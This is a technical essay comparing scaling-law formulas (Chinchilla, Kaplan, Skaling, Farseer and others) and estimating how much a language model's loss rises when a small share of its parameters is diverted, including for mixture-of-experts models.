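Much of the ambiguity comes from E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. A training run measures only the total loss, so researchers have to infer E. When a curve flattens, it may be close to its floor, or it may be slowly approaching a lower one. Settling the question would require runs that come close to the floor, and the fitted runs don't.

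Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the irreducible loss, E, hard to estimate because the other coefficients can shift to offset a change in it. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) found the same problem when fitting separate samples of 128 runs, with models of 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimates of E varied widely. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) argues that E and the shape of the curve are a single degree of freedom, so a fitted E doesn't measure the real irreducible loss.

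The choice of E affects the estimated value of a parameter because it changes α. If the loss floor E is lower, more of the observed loss counts as reducible, so the same measured fall is a smaller proportion of the reducible loss and the exponent is smaller. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fitted loss against compute and found that lowering E reduced every exponent. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* that leaving E out altogether can make exponents look less than half their proper size.

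A smaller α raises the value of a parameter at frontier scale. The slope within the data stays about the same, since the runs measure it, but it declines more slowly as models grow. Two published fits to the Chinchilla runs illustrate the effect. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* fitted 217 of the runs in several ways. Minimising the squared error gave

L = 1.9051 + 4.0005/N^0.3511 + 1.0509/D^0.4587

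while the Huber loss gave

L = 1.8267 + 3.7066/N^0.3240 + 1.0386/D^0.4080

In both formulas, N is in millions of parameters and D is in billions of tokens. The table compares their predictions.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss, squared-error fit | Loss, Huber fit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3 billion | 3.334 | 3.324 | 0.010 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.525 | 2.528 | 0.003 |
| 10 billion | 16 billion | 2.357 | 2.349 | 0.008 |
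| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.948 | 1.887 | 0.060 |

For the first three models, which lie within the range of the data, the two fits predict losses that differ by no more than the error in reading losses from the figure. At a trillion parameters, the predictions differ by 0.060 nats. The size slopes differ by 3% at a billion parameters (0.124 and 0.128) and by 24% at a trillion (0.0110 and 0.0137). Diverting 1% of the trillion-parameter model raises the loss by 0.000111 nats under the first fit and 0.000138 under the second.

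The gap between the two fits' predicted losses is more than 400 times the increase in loss that either fit predicts from diverting 1% of the model's parameters, but the predicted increases differ by only a quarter. Most of the gap comes from E, which drops out of the derivative. A scaling law can therefore give a useful estimate of this increase even if it is far too imprecise to predict the model's loss to within 0.0001 nats.

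Videau and colleagues avoided the problem by removing E from the fit. They compared pairs of runs in which one model had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other and reached a lower loss. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels E, which is the same for both. They fitted the remaining constants to these differences, then set E to the median residual.

For the Chinchilla formula, this method cut the average error on models that were larger and trained on more data than any in the fit, from 2.46% to 0.79% in one dataset and from 5.17% to 3.67% in another. That suggests a poorly estimated floor had been distorting the other coefficients. On the original Chinchilla runs, however, the error for the largest models rose from 1.16% to 1.52%, so the method is not a reliable correction for the size term used in the 405B example.

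### How far the frontier lies beyond the data

Llama 3.1 405B is 25 times the size of the largest model in the Chinchilla fits, and a trillion-parameter model is 62 times as large. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws and found no consensus on how far researchers can safely extrapolate. Only 13 of the papers trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters, so the Chinchilla runs are large by the standards of the field.

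*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes that the effect of uncertainty in the exponent grows with the logarithm of the distance from the data. With the slope at one billion parameters held fixed, an error of 0.01 in α changes the size slope by about 6% at 405 billion parameters (Llama's size) and 7% at a trillion, so most of the uncertainty from α at a trillion parameters is already present at 405 billion.

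The Chinchilla formula also limits how far the estimates can be too low. Because α is positive, the size slope always falls as N grows, so it can't be higher at the frontier than at the edge of the data, 16.2 billion parameters. The slope there is 0.047 in the corrected fit and 0.052 in the Huber fit. If those values are about right, diverting 1% of any larger model raises its loss by at most about 0.0005 nats, however small α is. That limit is about three times the corrected estimate for the 405B model and between four and five times the estimate for a trillion parameters. There is no similar limit on the low side, since a larger α would make the slope fall faster.

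### Fits to other training runs

Fitting the formula to models trained on other text is a better test than refitting the Chinchilla data. Videau and colleagues did this with a grid of 134 training runs on text that was 60% web pages, 30% code and 10% mathematics. The models used for the fit and most of the tests had 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters. They obtained α = 0.34, A of about 500 and E = 1.75. For 405 billion parameters, these values give a size slope of about 0.019, roughly a quarter above the corrected Chinchilla figure. Rounding α to two decimals alone makes this slope uncertain by about 14% either way.

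The result depended heavily on which runs went into the fit. Fitting only the smallest models and the shortest training runs raised α to 0.52 and E to 2.16, and cut the size slope at 405 billion parameters by a factor of four. On Farseer, a public grid of 404 runs, the same change raised α from 0.27 to 0.39 and cut the slope by a factor of about three. In both cases, the floor E and the exponent α rose together.

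The restricted fits deserve less weight because they predicted large models much less accurately. On the team's own grid, the error for the largest models trained on the most data was 14.6%, compared with 5.2% for the full fit. In the restricted fit, A also reached the search's upper limit. Even so, the choice of runs can move the estimate much more than the correction to the original Chinchilla fit did.

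Developers of frontier models have published less about the value of a parameter. The exponents published for Llama 3 and for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek describe how the best model size and the best amount of data grow with compute, and they depend only on the ratio β/α. In DeepSeek's experiments, tabulated in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, the ratio was 0.82 on an early version of its training data, 1.10 on a later version and 1.37 on a public web corpus. The training text evidently affects how loss scales, but we can't tell from the ratio whether α or β changed.

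### Bias in fits at fixed compute

Meta and DeepSeek obtained these exponents by training models of several sizes at each of several compute budgets. For each budget, they plotted loss against the logarithm of size or data, fitted a parabola and took its lowest point as the optimum. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* showed that this method is biased even when the data contain no noise. A parabola is symmetric, but if α and β differ, the true curve rises more steeply on one side of the optimum than on the other, which shifts the parabola's lowest point away from the true optimum.

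The parabola method's error is a constant factor if researchers sample the same range around the optimum at every level of compute, so the growth exponents are still correct, but they are wrong too if the samples drift off centre as compute grows. For the published Llama 3 runs, the parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the whole formula did. Training on that many tokens would waste an estimated 6.5% of the compute, worth about $1.4 million.

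This bias affects where the optimum lies, and therefore whether a parameter or a token is worth more at the margin. Meta's scaling law recommended 16.55 trillion tokens for Llama's compute. Removing the 60% excess leaves about 10.3 trillion, and the same compute then allows about 610 billion parameters. The bias doesn't affect the estimated value of a parameter, because the corrected Chinchilla coefficients come from a direct fit.

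That is close to the optimum from the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, which is 618 billion parameters and 10.2 trillion tokens. Both sets of runs suggest that Llama 3.1 405B is smaller than optimal for its compute, so having 1% fewer parameters would raise its loss more than training on 1% fewer tokens.

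## How much the answer moves when the formula changes

Every estimate so far uses the Chinchilla formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β. It assumes that the loss has a constant floor E and that the value of a parameter doesn't depend on the amount of training text. Other published formulas drop one or both assumptions, and for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, some of them give a value per parameter several times as high.

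The comparison again uses the size slope, −N × dL/dN, at N = 4.05 × 10^11 parameters and D = 1.56 × 10^13 tokens. The corrected Chinchilla coefficients give a slope of 0.0154, so diverting 1% of the parameters raises the loss by 0.000155 nats per token.

### Kaplan's formula has no floor

Kaplan and colleagues published the earliest of these formulas in 2020:

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

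N_c, D_c, α_N and α_D are fitted constants. With unlimited data, the formula reduces to (N_c/N)^α_N, which falls towards zero as the model grows. Kaplan and colleagues knew that real loss can't reach zero and expected their trends to level off, but they saw no sign of levelling off in their runs and didn't include a minimum loss in the formula.

Differentiating with respect to N gives

dL/dN = −α_N × L × s/N

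where s is the share of the bracket that comes from its first term. The size slope is therefore α_N × L × s. The published fit has α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13, so for the 405B model:

(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) = 158^0.738 ≈ 41.9

D_c/D ≈ 1.15

L = 43.1^0.103 ≈ 1.473

s = 41.9/43.1 ≈ 0.973

size slope = 0.076 × 1.473 × 0.973 ≈ 0.109

Diverting 1% of the parameters then raises the loss by about 0.0011 nats, and diverting 10% raises it by 0.0115. Both figures are seven times the Chinchilla estimates.

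The results differ because Kaplan's formula has no floor. In the Chinchilla formula, extra parameters can only reduce the size term, which is 0.044 nats out of a total of 1.893. In Kaplan's formula they reduce the whole loss, and each doubling of the model multiplies it by about 0.95 at any size. The loss added by diverting a fixed share of parameters therefore hardly falls with scale. If parameters and data both grow tenfold from Llama's values, it falls by a factor of 1.2, compared with 2.2 under the Chinchilla formula.

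The two formulas nearly agree at small scale. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, Kaplan's formula gives a size slope of 0.144 and the corrected Chinchilla formula gives 0.124. Kaplan's largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so almost all of the sevenfold gap comes from extrapolating to a model 270 times as large.

Kaplan's formula has a constant exponent, so adding 1% more parameters lowers the loss by 0.076% at every model size. Under the Chinchilla formula with unlimited data, the reduction is the same at about 360 million parameters, which is within the range of Kaplan's runs, but only 0.008% at 405 billion.

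### What later work found wrong with Kaplan's fit

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found a power of about 0.5. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice built models that were too large for their training data. Hoffmann's team attributed the difference to the learning-rate schedule, but two later studies found other causes.

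Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, traced most of the discrepancy to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team left out embeddings, which make up half of a Chinchilla-family model with about ten million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to generate artificial loss curves for 20 models in Kaplan's size range, then counted parameters and compute as Kaplan had. The best model size appeared to grow as compute to the power 0.78 with the corrected coefficients, or 0.74 with the original ones. They also trained five models with 0.8 million to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent from these runs was 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

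Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the procedure one step at a time.

| Procedure | Power of compute for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's procedure | 0.835 |
| Also counting the final layer's computation | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up, when the learning rate rises | 0.602 |
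| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

Kaplan's warm-up was so long that some small models reached their compute-optimal stopping point before it ended. Matching the decay schedule, which Hoffmann's team had suggested as the cause, changed little.

These findings overturn Kaplan's advice on model size, but they don't by themselves refute the figure of 0.0011 nats. They concern the best split of compute between parameters and data, while the size slope depends on the loss surface. Kaplan and colleagues fitted that surface to models trained until their test loss stopped improving, so an overlong warm-up should have mattered less in that fit.

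The missing floor is a more direct problem. Pearce and Song name it as one reason Kaplan's team found that loss falls so slowly with compute. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor fit the losses of their tuned models and correctly predicted the loss of a larger run. The estimated floor was much less certain, falling from 2.01 to 1.68 nats when they added two lower-compute measurements to the fit.

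The Chinchilla runs also include models large enough to test Kaplan's extrapolation. For 16.2 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, Kaplan's formula gives a size slope of 0.127, nearly three times the 0.047 in the corrected Chinchilla fit. Differences in text and vocabulary are unlikely to explain this gap, since the two slopes are close at a billion parameters.

Kaplan and colleagues also predicted where their formulas would fail. Their law for compute eventually predicts a lower loss than their law for data allows, and the two cross at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 8.6 × 10^23 operations. They estimated that these values could be off by about a factor of ten either way. Llama used 44 times that compute and 15.6 times that many tokens, so it lies beyond the crossing point even at the upper end of the range. The formula also predicts a loss of 1.47 nats for Llama, which is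 below their rough guess of 1.7 nats for the entropy of text. The sevenfold figure is best read as an estimate that assumes the loss never starts to level off, and the larger Chinchilla runs are evidence against that assumption.

### Measuring the value of a parameter directly

Kaplan's formula also differs from the Chinchilla formula in making the value of a parameter depend on the amount of data. Videau and colleagues tested for this dependence before choosing a formula of their own. They used the Farseer grid, whose 404 runs cover 25 model sizes and 55 amounts of text. At each point they fitted a small curved surface to the nearest runs, giving closer runs more weight, and took the derivatives from its coefficients.

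The measured value of a parameter falls with model size N roughly as N^−1.3. In the Chinchilla formula, it falls as N^−(α+1), which is N^−1.35 with the corrected coefficients, so the two agree well on the effect of size. But the measured value also rises with the amount of training data D, roughly as D^0.13, so ten times as much text makes a parameter worth about 35% more.

A more sensitive test is the mixed derivative, ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the effect of an extra parameter changes as data increases. In any formula that adds a function of N to a function of D, this derivative is zero whatever the coefficients, because differentiating with respect to N removes the function of D. On the Farseer grid, the estimates were non-zero throughout and mostly negative, so over most of the grid, increasing parameters and data together lowers the loss by more than the sum of their separate effects.

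### The Skaling law

To allow for this, Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two Chinchilla terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is the Chinchilla formula when k = 1, and Kaplan's when E = 0, β = 1 and k equals Kaplan's α_D. Kaplan's team had mentioned in a footnote a similar formula without a floor. They did not use it because they expected the effect of limited data to follow whole powers of 1/D, an expectation they called speculative.

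Writing u for the sum inside the brackets, the derivative is

dL/dN = −kαA/N^(α+1) × u^(k−1)

An extra parameter reduces u by the same amount however much text the model trains on. But the loss above the floor is u^k, and when k is below 1, this curve is steeper at smaller u, so the same reduction in u removes more loss. More text makes u smaller and therefore makes each extra parameter worth more. This is plausibly because a large model needs enough text to use its capacity.

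Adding a third term containing both N and D to the Chinchilla formula would be a simpler repair, but Videau and colleagues explain why it fails. The term would have to be negative to make the mixed derivative negative, and it would then push the loss up as it shrank towards zero with increasing model size. On the measured data it would shrink more slowly than the ordinary size term, so the formula would predict that adding parameters to a very large model trained on little text raises the loss.

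Meta fitted three formulas to two grids of training runs, its own and one called Farseer, and tested them on runs left out of the fit. The third formula, also called Farseer, comes from the team that built the Farseer grid. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the loss.

| Grid | Runs predicted | Chinchilla | Skaling | Farseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | Within the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 1.73 |
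| Farseer | Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 2.37 |
| Farseer | More data | 1.98 | 0.88 | 4.13 |
| Farseer | Far beyond the range | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.43 |
| Meta | Within the fitted range | 0.81 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
| Meta | Larger models | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| Meta | More data | 1.44 | 0.58 | 4.45 |
| Meta | Far beyond the range | 5.17 | 0.70 | 3.98 |

The Skaling law is the most accurate in every row, but the evidence is most limited for runs far beyond the range, which matter most for the 405B estimate. Those rows cover only seven Farseer runs and three Meta runs, the largest with 25 billion parameters. On the seven Farseer runs, the Skaling law improves on Chinchilla far less than keeping E out of the Chinchilla fit did.

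The coupling is also weaker in the original Chinchilla runs, where k is 0.77, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 on the two full grids. For the largest models in the Chinchilla runs, the Skaling law is slightly less accurate than the Chinchilla formula (1.28% error against 1.16%). Videau and colleagues attribute part of the variation in k to differences in training recipes. Poorly tuned runs, for example, could hide an interaction between parameters and data.

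### The 405B example under the Skaling law

On Meta's grid, the fitted coefficients are A = 5.3 × 10^6, B = 7.1 × 10^6, α = 0.73, β = 0.63, k = 0.31 and E = 1.14. For the 405B model they give:

A/N^α ≈ 0.0178

B/D^β ≈ 0.0346

u ≈ 0.0525

u^k ≈ 0.401

size slope = kα × (0.0178/0.0525) × 0.401 ≈ 0.031

Under the Skaling formula, diverting 1% of the parameters raises the loss by about 0.00031 nats, twice the corrected Chinchilla estimate. Part of that difference arises because the two estimates were fitted to different training runs. Fitting the Chinchilla formula to the same grid of runs as Skaling gives 0.00019 nats, so changing only the formula raises the estimate by a factor of 1.6. The Skaling figure is uncertain by about 10% because α is rounded to two decimals.

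As with Kaplan's formula, the disagreement appears only in extrapolation. For a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, the two fits to Meta's grid predict nearly the same loss (2.643 and 2.640 nats), and the Skaling slope is lower than the Chinchilla slope (0.130 against 0.148). The Skaling slope then declines more slowly and is well above the Chinchilla slope by 405 billion parameters, about 190 times the size of the largest model in the fit.

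The amount of text now matters too. The table keeps the model at 405 billion parameters and changes only the training data.

| Training tokens | Size slope | Approximate cost of diverting 1% (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.56 trillion | 0.014 | 0.00014 |
| 15.6 trillion | 0.031 | 0.00031 |
| 156 trillion | 0.050 | 0.00050 |
| Unlimited | 0.065 | 0.00065 |

Under the Chinchilla formula, the added loss would be the same in every row. That formula's upper limit of about 0.0005 nats for larger models doesn't hold under the Skaling law either, because developers usually train larger models on more text, which raises the slope again. If parameters and data both grow tenfold from Llama's values, the loss added by diverting a fixed share still falls, but by a factor of 1.9 rather than 2.2.

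Removing 1% of a compute-optimal model's parameters still raises the loss as much as removing 1% of its tokens when the formula changes. The outer power k affects how much loss a given u produces, but the same split of compute minimizes both u and the loss. It is less clear than before whether Llama is near that split. With the coefficients from Meta's grid, removing 1% of the tokens raises the loss 1.7 times as much as removing 1% of the parameters. With those from the Farseer grid, the two increases are about equal, and with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, removing parameters raises the loss more.

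The Skaling law's size slope depends less on which runs go into the fit than the Chinchilla law's does. Restricting the fit to the smallest models and the shortest runs cut the Chinchilla slope by a factor of three or four, but it lowers the Skaling slope by only about a quarter on both grids, from 0.031 to 0.024 on Meta's.

The Skaling law still leaves the floor, E, uncertain. Lowering k makes the loss decline more slowly at large scale, so a fit can offset a smaller k with a lower E. On Meta's grid, E falls from 1.75 under the Chinchilla formula to 1.14 under the Skaling law. On the Farseer grid, where losses are on a different scale, it falls from 0.45 to 0.03. Videau and colleagues don't believe the real floor there is near zero, but none of their runs is large enough to show where it is.

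That ambiguity affects the estimated value of a parameter. On the Farseer grid, the Skaling slope extrapolated to 405 billion parameters is about three times the Chinchilla slope. Most of the reducible loss in the Skaling extrapolation falls under the irreducible term in the Chinchilla fit.

### Farseer

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, allow the effect of data to change with model size in a more flexible way. Their Farseer formula has the form

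L = U(N) + V(N) × D^(−w(N))

Here U is the part of the loss that data can't reduce in a model of a given size. V sets the size of the data term, and w sets how fast it falls. In the Chinchilla formula, V and w are constants, so more text helps every model at the same rate.

Li and colleagues estimated these functions in stages from a grid they had built by training about 1,000 models. For each model size, they compared the loss at one amount of text with the loss at √2 times as much. Subtracting one from the other cancels U and leaves only the effect of data, from which they could read V and w for that size. They then fitted smooth curves through the values for different sizes. Finally, they subtracted the data term from the measured losses and fitted U to the average of what remained. The result has nine coefficients:

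U(N) = exp(−0.021 × N^0.169 − 0.091)

V(N) = exp(88.01 × N^−0.1 − 6.287)

w(N) = exp(−0.124 × N^0.123 + 0.424)

The derivative with respect to N has three parts:

dL/dN = U′ + D^(−w) × (V′ − V × w′ × ln D)

U and V both fall as the model grows, which lowers the loss. But the exponent w also falls, from about 0.31 at a billion parameters to 0.06 at 405 billion, which makes the data term larger. Li and colleagues found the full expression too complex to analyse by hand, so they checked numerically that adding parameters always lowers the loss in the range they studied.

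Li and colleagues fitted the Farseer formula to models with up to 6.4 billion parameters and used it to predict six further runs. The average error was 0.50%, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula, and the error for a model with 25.1 billion parameters was 0.47%. Videau and colleagues couldn't match this accuracy. Their version of the formula had an average error of 2.43% on runs far beyond the Farseer grid, and the original staged fitting procedure did not do significantly better under their tests. Li and colleagues had also found the formula difficult to fit. When they estimated all nine coefficients at once, the errors were about ten times as large as with the staged procedure.

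Pearce and Song recommend counting embedding parameters because leaving them out distorted Kaplan's results. But Li and colleagues found that including them more than quadrupled the prediction error for the 25.1-billion-parameter model.

Farseer measures loss in bits per character instead of nats per token, so the slopes here are percentages of the predicted loss. At one billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the slope with respect to model size is about 7% for both Farseer and the Skaling fit to the same grid, and 5.5% for the Chinchilla fit. At Llama's parameter and token counts, it is 11% for Farseer, 7% for Skaling and 1.7% for Chinchilla.

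The 11% deserves little weight because Llama is 64 times the size of the largest model in the fit, and the formula's lower limit on loss is unrealistic. As N grows without limit, U and w go to zero and the predicted loss approaches 0.002 bits per character, far too little for natural text. The extrapolation also reverses the effect of data. For a billion-parameter model, increasing the text from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens raises the value of a parameter, as Videau and colleagues measured. At 405 billion parameters, the same formula makes a parameter worth less as data increases, because the growing data term begins to dominate the change.

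### The noisy quadratic system

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* derives a formula from a simplified picture of training that replaces the network with an infinite list of independent directions, in decreasing order of importance. At the start of training, direction n adds P/n^p to the loss. A model with N parameters can learn only the first N directions, so the remaining directions still add their full initial amounts to the loss after training.

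Each training update closes a fraction x of the remaining distance along a direction, and x is smaller for less important directions. After K updates, the contribution of a learned direction has shrunk to (1−x)^(2K) times its original value. Each update uses a small batch of text, which adds some random error, though larger batches add less.

In this picture, adding a parameter means allowing the model to learn one more direction. With a constant learning rate, the terms combine into a simple expression for the resulting fall in loss:

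value of a parameter = [1 − (1−x)^(2K)] × (P/n^p − noise)

The square bracket measures how much of the new direction the model has time to learn. It is zero before training starts and approaches one after a very long run. Longer training therefore makes a parameter worth more, which is one explanation for the negative mixed derivative in the Farseer runs. If the bracket equals one and the noise is negligible, only P/n^p remains, which is the same power law as the Chinchilla value of a parameter, with p = α + 1.

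Only the formula with the noise term allows an extra parameter to raise the loss. This can happen when batches are small enough that the random error from training the parameter outweighs what the model learns with it. Diverting such a parameter would not increase the loss. The full system also adjusts the learning rate during training to imitate the effect of normalisation layers, which makes the expression more complicated.

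The noisy quadratic system predicted larger runs better than the Chinchilla formula did. The experiments used models of up to 2 billion parameters and kept the runs that used the most compute out of the fit. When the largest test run used about 1,000 times the compute of the largest fitted run, the Chinchilla formula's error on runs of varying model size was 3.6 times that of the noisy quadratic system. Its error was about twice as large at 64 times the compute, and the two performed similarly up to about 20 times. The Chinchilla formula matched the runs used in the fit more closely in every case.

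A gap of 1,000 times in compute is close to the gap in the 405B example, where Llama used about 3,000 times the compute of the largest Chinchilla run. But the models in these experiments had a vocabulary of only 3,000 tokens and read passages of 128 tokens, so an estimate of added loss for Llama based on them would mean little.

### When the training text repeats

The estimates so far assume that the model is trained only on new text. If a developer runs out of text and repeats it, a model with extra parameters has less left to learn with them and can start to memorise the training set.

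Kaplan's formula covers a version of this case. Kaplan and colleagues trained models on fixed subsets of their data and stopped when the loss on unseen text no longer improved, so D in their formula is the size of the dataset, however many times the model reads it. The share s in the size slope accounts for a shortage of data, because a small dataset makes D_c/D large and leaves the size term with a small share of the bracket.

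| Unique tokens | s | Size slope of a billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 22 billion | 0.81 | 0.146 |
| 1 billion | 0.16 | 0.035 |

Reducing the dataset from 22 billion tokens to 1 billion cuts the value of a parameter by a factor of about four. Both cases lie within the range of Kaplan's runs, so this result doesn't depend on the long extrapolation that undermines the 405B figure. The Chinchilla formula would give 0.124 in both rows.

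Once data is the main constraint, the size slope also falls much faster as the model grows, roughly as N^−0.74. Making the model ten times larger then reduces the increase in loss from diverting a fixed share of its parameters by a factor of about five. If a model is far too large for its dataset, diverting a substantial share of its parameters would cause almost no increase in loss.

The size of this effect depends on how developers train on repeated text. Kaplan's team discouraged memorisation with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but kept the rate at 10% in every run. They warned that better regularisation could change their results. If it let larger models keep improving on the same text, their extra parameters would regain some of their value.

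A 2023 law by Muennighoff and colleagues extends the Chinchilla formula to repeated data. As Videau and colleagues describe it, the law keeps the two separate terms but replaces the actual numbers of tokens and parameters with effective ones. If N′ is the effective number of parameters, the value of a real one becomes

αA/N′^(α+1) × dN′/dN

The last factor, s, is the number of effective parameters that one more real parameter adds. When s is close to zero, the model has surplus parameters, and diverting a few of them raises the loss very little. Under Kaplan's formula, s is 0.97 for Llama's 15.6 trillion tokens, so a shortage of text only slightly reduces the value of the model's parameters.

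### The costs side by side

The table gives results for a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The loss increases in nats are only roughly comparable, because the fits use different text and tokenisers. Kaplan and colleagues expect a change of tokeniser to multiply the whole loss by a constant, so the last column gives each increase as a percentage of the loss predicted by the same formula. This removes the effect of the constant but not of the differences in text. The Farseer fits appear only in that column because their losses are not in nats per token.

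| Formula | Runs fitted | Floor (nats) | Cost of diverting 1% (nats) | Cost of diverting 10% (nats) | Cost of diverting 1% (% of loss) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, corrected | Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.000155 | 0.00165 | 0.008 |
| Chinchilla | Meta | 1.75 | 0.00019 | 0.0021 | 0.010 |
| Skaling | Meta | 1.14 | 0.00031 | 0.0033 | 0.020 |
| Skaling, cheapest runs only | Meta | 1.18 | 0.00024 | 0.0026 | 0.016 |
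| Kaplan | WebText2 | 0 | 0.0011 | 0.0115 | 0.074 |
| Chinchilla | Farseer | – | – | – | 0.017 |
| Skaling | Farseer | – | – | – | 0.069 |
| Farseer | Farseer | – | – | – | 0.11 |

The highest percentages all come from fits whose floor is zero or close to it. The floor for natural text must be above zero, but the runs don't determine how far above. Switching from the Chinchilla formula to the Skaling formula changes the estimate by a factor of 1.6 on Meta's grid and raises the percentage by a factor of four on the Farseer grid.

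## Which parameters to count in sparse and low-precision models

The formulas so far describe dense models, but the leading open-weight models of 2026 are mixtures of experts, which use only a few percent of their parameters for each token. They therefore have two parameter counts, total and active, and the estimated value of a parameter can differ a hundredfold depending on which count goes into the formula.

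### Total and active parameters

Most of a transformer's weights are in its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A mixture of experts replaces these layers with sets of parallel networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. Many models also have one or two shared experts that process every token. The total parameter count includes every weight in the model. The active count includes only the weights that process a given token, which are those in the chosen experts, any shared experts and the rest of the network, such as attention.

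Adding experts makes a model larger with little extra computation. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that the usual rule for training compute still works if it counts only active parameters. By that rule, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, a thirteenth as many as Llama 3.1 405B, although Kimi K2 has 2.5 times as many parameters.

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, 104 billion of them active. DeepSeek trained both of its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so any figure for those is a guess.

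The table applies the corrected Chinchilla formula to each count. The last two columns give the rise in loss, in nats per token, from diverting 1% of the parameters counted.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Cost of 1%, using total | Cost of 1%, using active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 0.000175 | 0.00051 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 0.000113 | 0.00037 |
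| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 0.000096 | 0.00032 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 0.000079 | 0.00025 |

Changing the total parameter count by 1% and changing the active count by 1% have effects on loss that differ only about threefold, but the two changes involve very different numbers of weights. In Kimi K2, 1% of the total is 10 billion weights and 1% of the active count is 320 million. One parameter is therefore worth 1.1 × 10^−14 nats using the total count and 1.2 × 10^−12 using the active count. Carlsmith's million parameters would be worth 1.1 × 10^−8 or 1.2 × 10^−6 nats, respectively.

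The choice between total and active parameters also affects whether a model counts as trained past its compute-optimal amount of data. Kimi K2 was trained on 15.5 tokens per total parameter, a little under Chinchilla's 20, but 484 per active parameter.

A sparse model's effective size can lie between its active and total parameter counts, so neither count is enough on its own. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters and performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion. The paper's own test model, with 17.5 billion total and 0.85 billion active, slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion after both were trained on the same trillion tokens. If Kimi K2's effective size also lies between its two counts, diverting 1% of its parameters would raise the loss by between 0.00011 and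 0.00037 nats under the dense formula.

### When both counts grow together

Laws fitted to mixtures of experts can replace the guess about effective size. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, fitted one of the first that let the amount of training data vary:

L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β

Here N is the total number of parameters, excluding embeddings. G is the granularity, the number of pieces into which each standard-sized expert is split. A higher G lets the router choose from more combinations of experts without changing the total or active parameter count. The fit uses more than 100 runs, with models of 129 million to 3.7 billion parameters.

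Krajewski and colleagues kept the expert layers at 64 times the size of the dense layers they replaced, so their models always had about 43 times as many total parameters as active ones. Their scaling law therefore can't separate the effects of the two counts. It gives only the increase in loss from shrinking both by the same percentage.

With a = 18.1, α = 0.115, g = 2.1, γ = 0.58 and a granularity of 8, removing 1% of a trillion-parameter model's parameters raises the loss by about 0.0009 nats. That is eight times the dense Chinchilla estimate for a trillion parameters, but much of the gap comes from the low floor, c = 0.47 nats. Krajewski and colleagues also fitted a dense law with the same floor, which is a fairer comparison. Their dense law gives 0.0006 nats for a trillion parameters and 0.0010 for 23 billion, the sparse model's active count. The sparse model's estimate again falls between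 the two, this time closer to the one for its active count.

### Separating total from active parameters

To separate the value of a total parameter from that of an active one, researchers have to vary the two counts independently. They can raise the total at a fixed active count by giving the router more experts to choose from, and raise the active count at a fixed total by using more of the same weights to process each token.

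Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained more than 280 models with up to 5 billion total and 2.7 billion active parameters. Some were dense, and the rest had between 2 and 32 experts in each layer, of which one processed each token. They fitted

L = c + a × Ê^δ × N_a^(α + γ ln Ê) + b × Ê^ω × D^(β + ζ ln Ê)

where N_a is the active count and Ê is an adjusted number of experts that levels off when there are very many. For any fixed number of experts, this reduces to the Chinchilla formula with its own coefficients:

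Dense: L = 1.3637 + 30.36/N_a^0.1817 + 53.98/D^0.1965

32 experts: L = 1.3637 + 16.54/N_a^0.1557 + 234.67/D^0.2652

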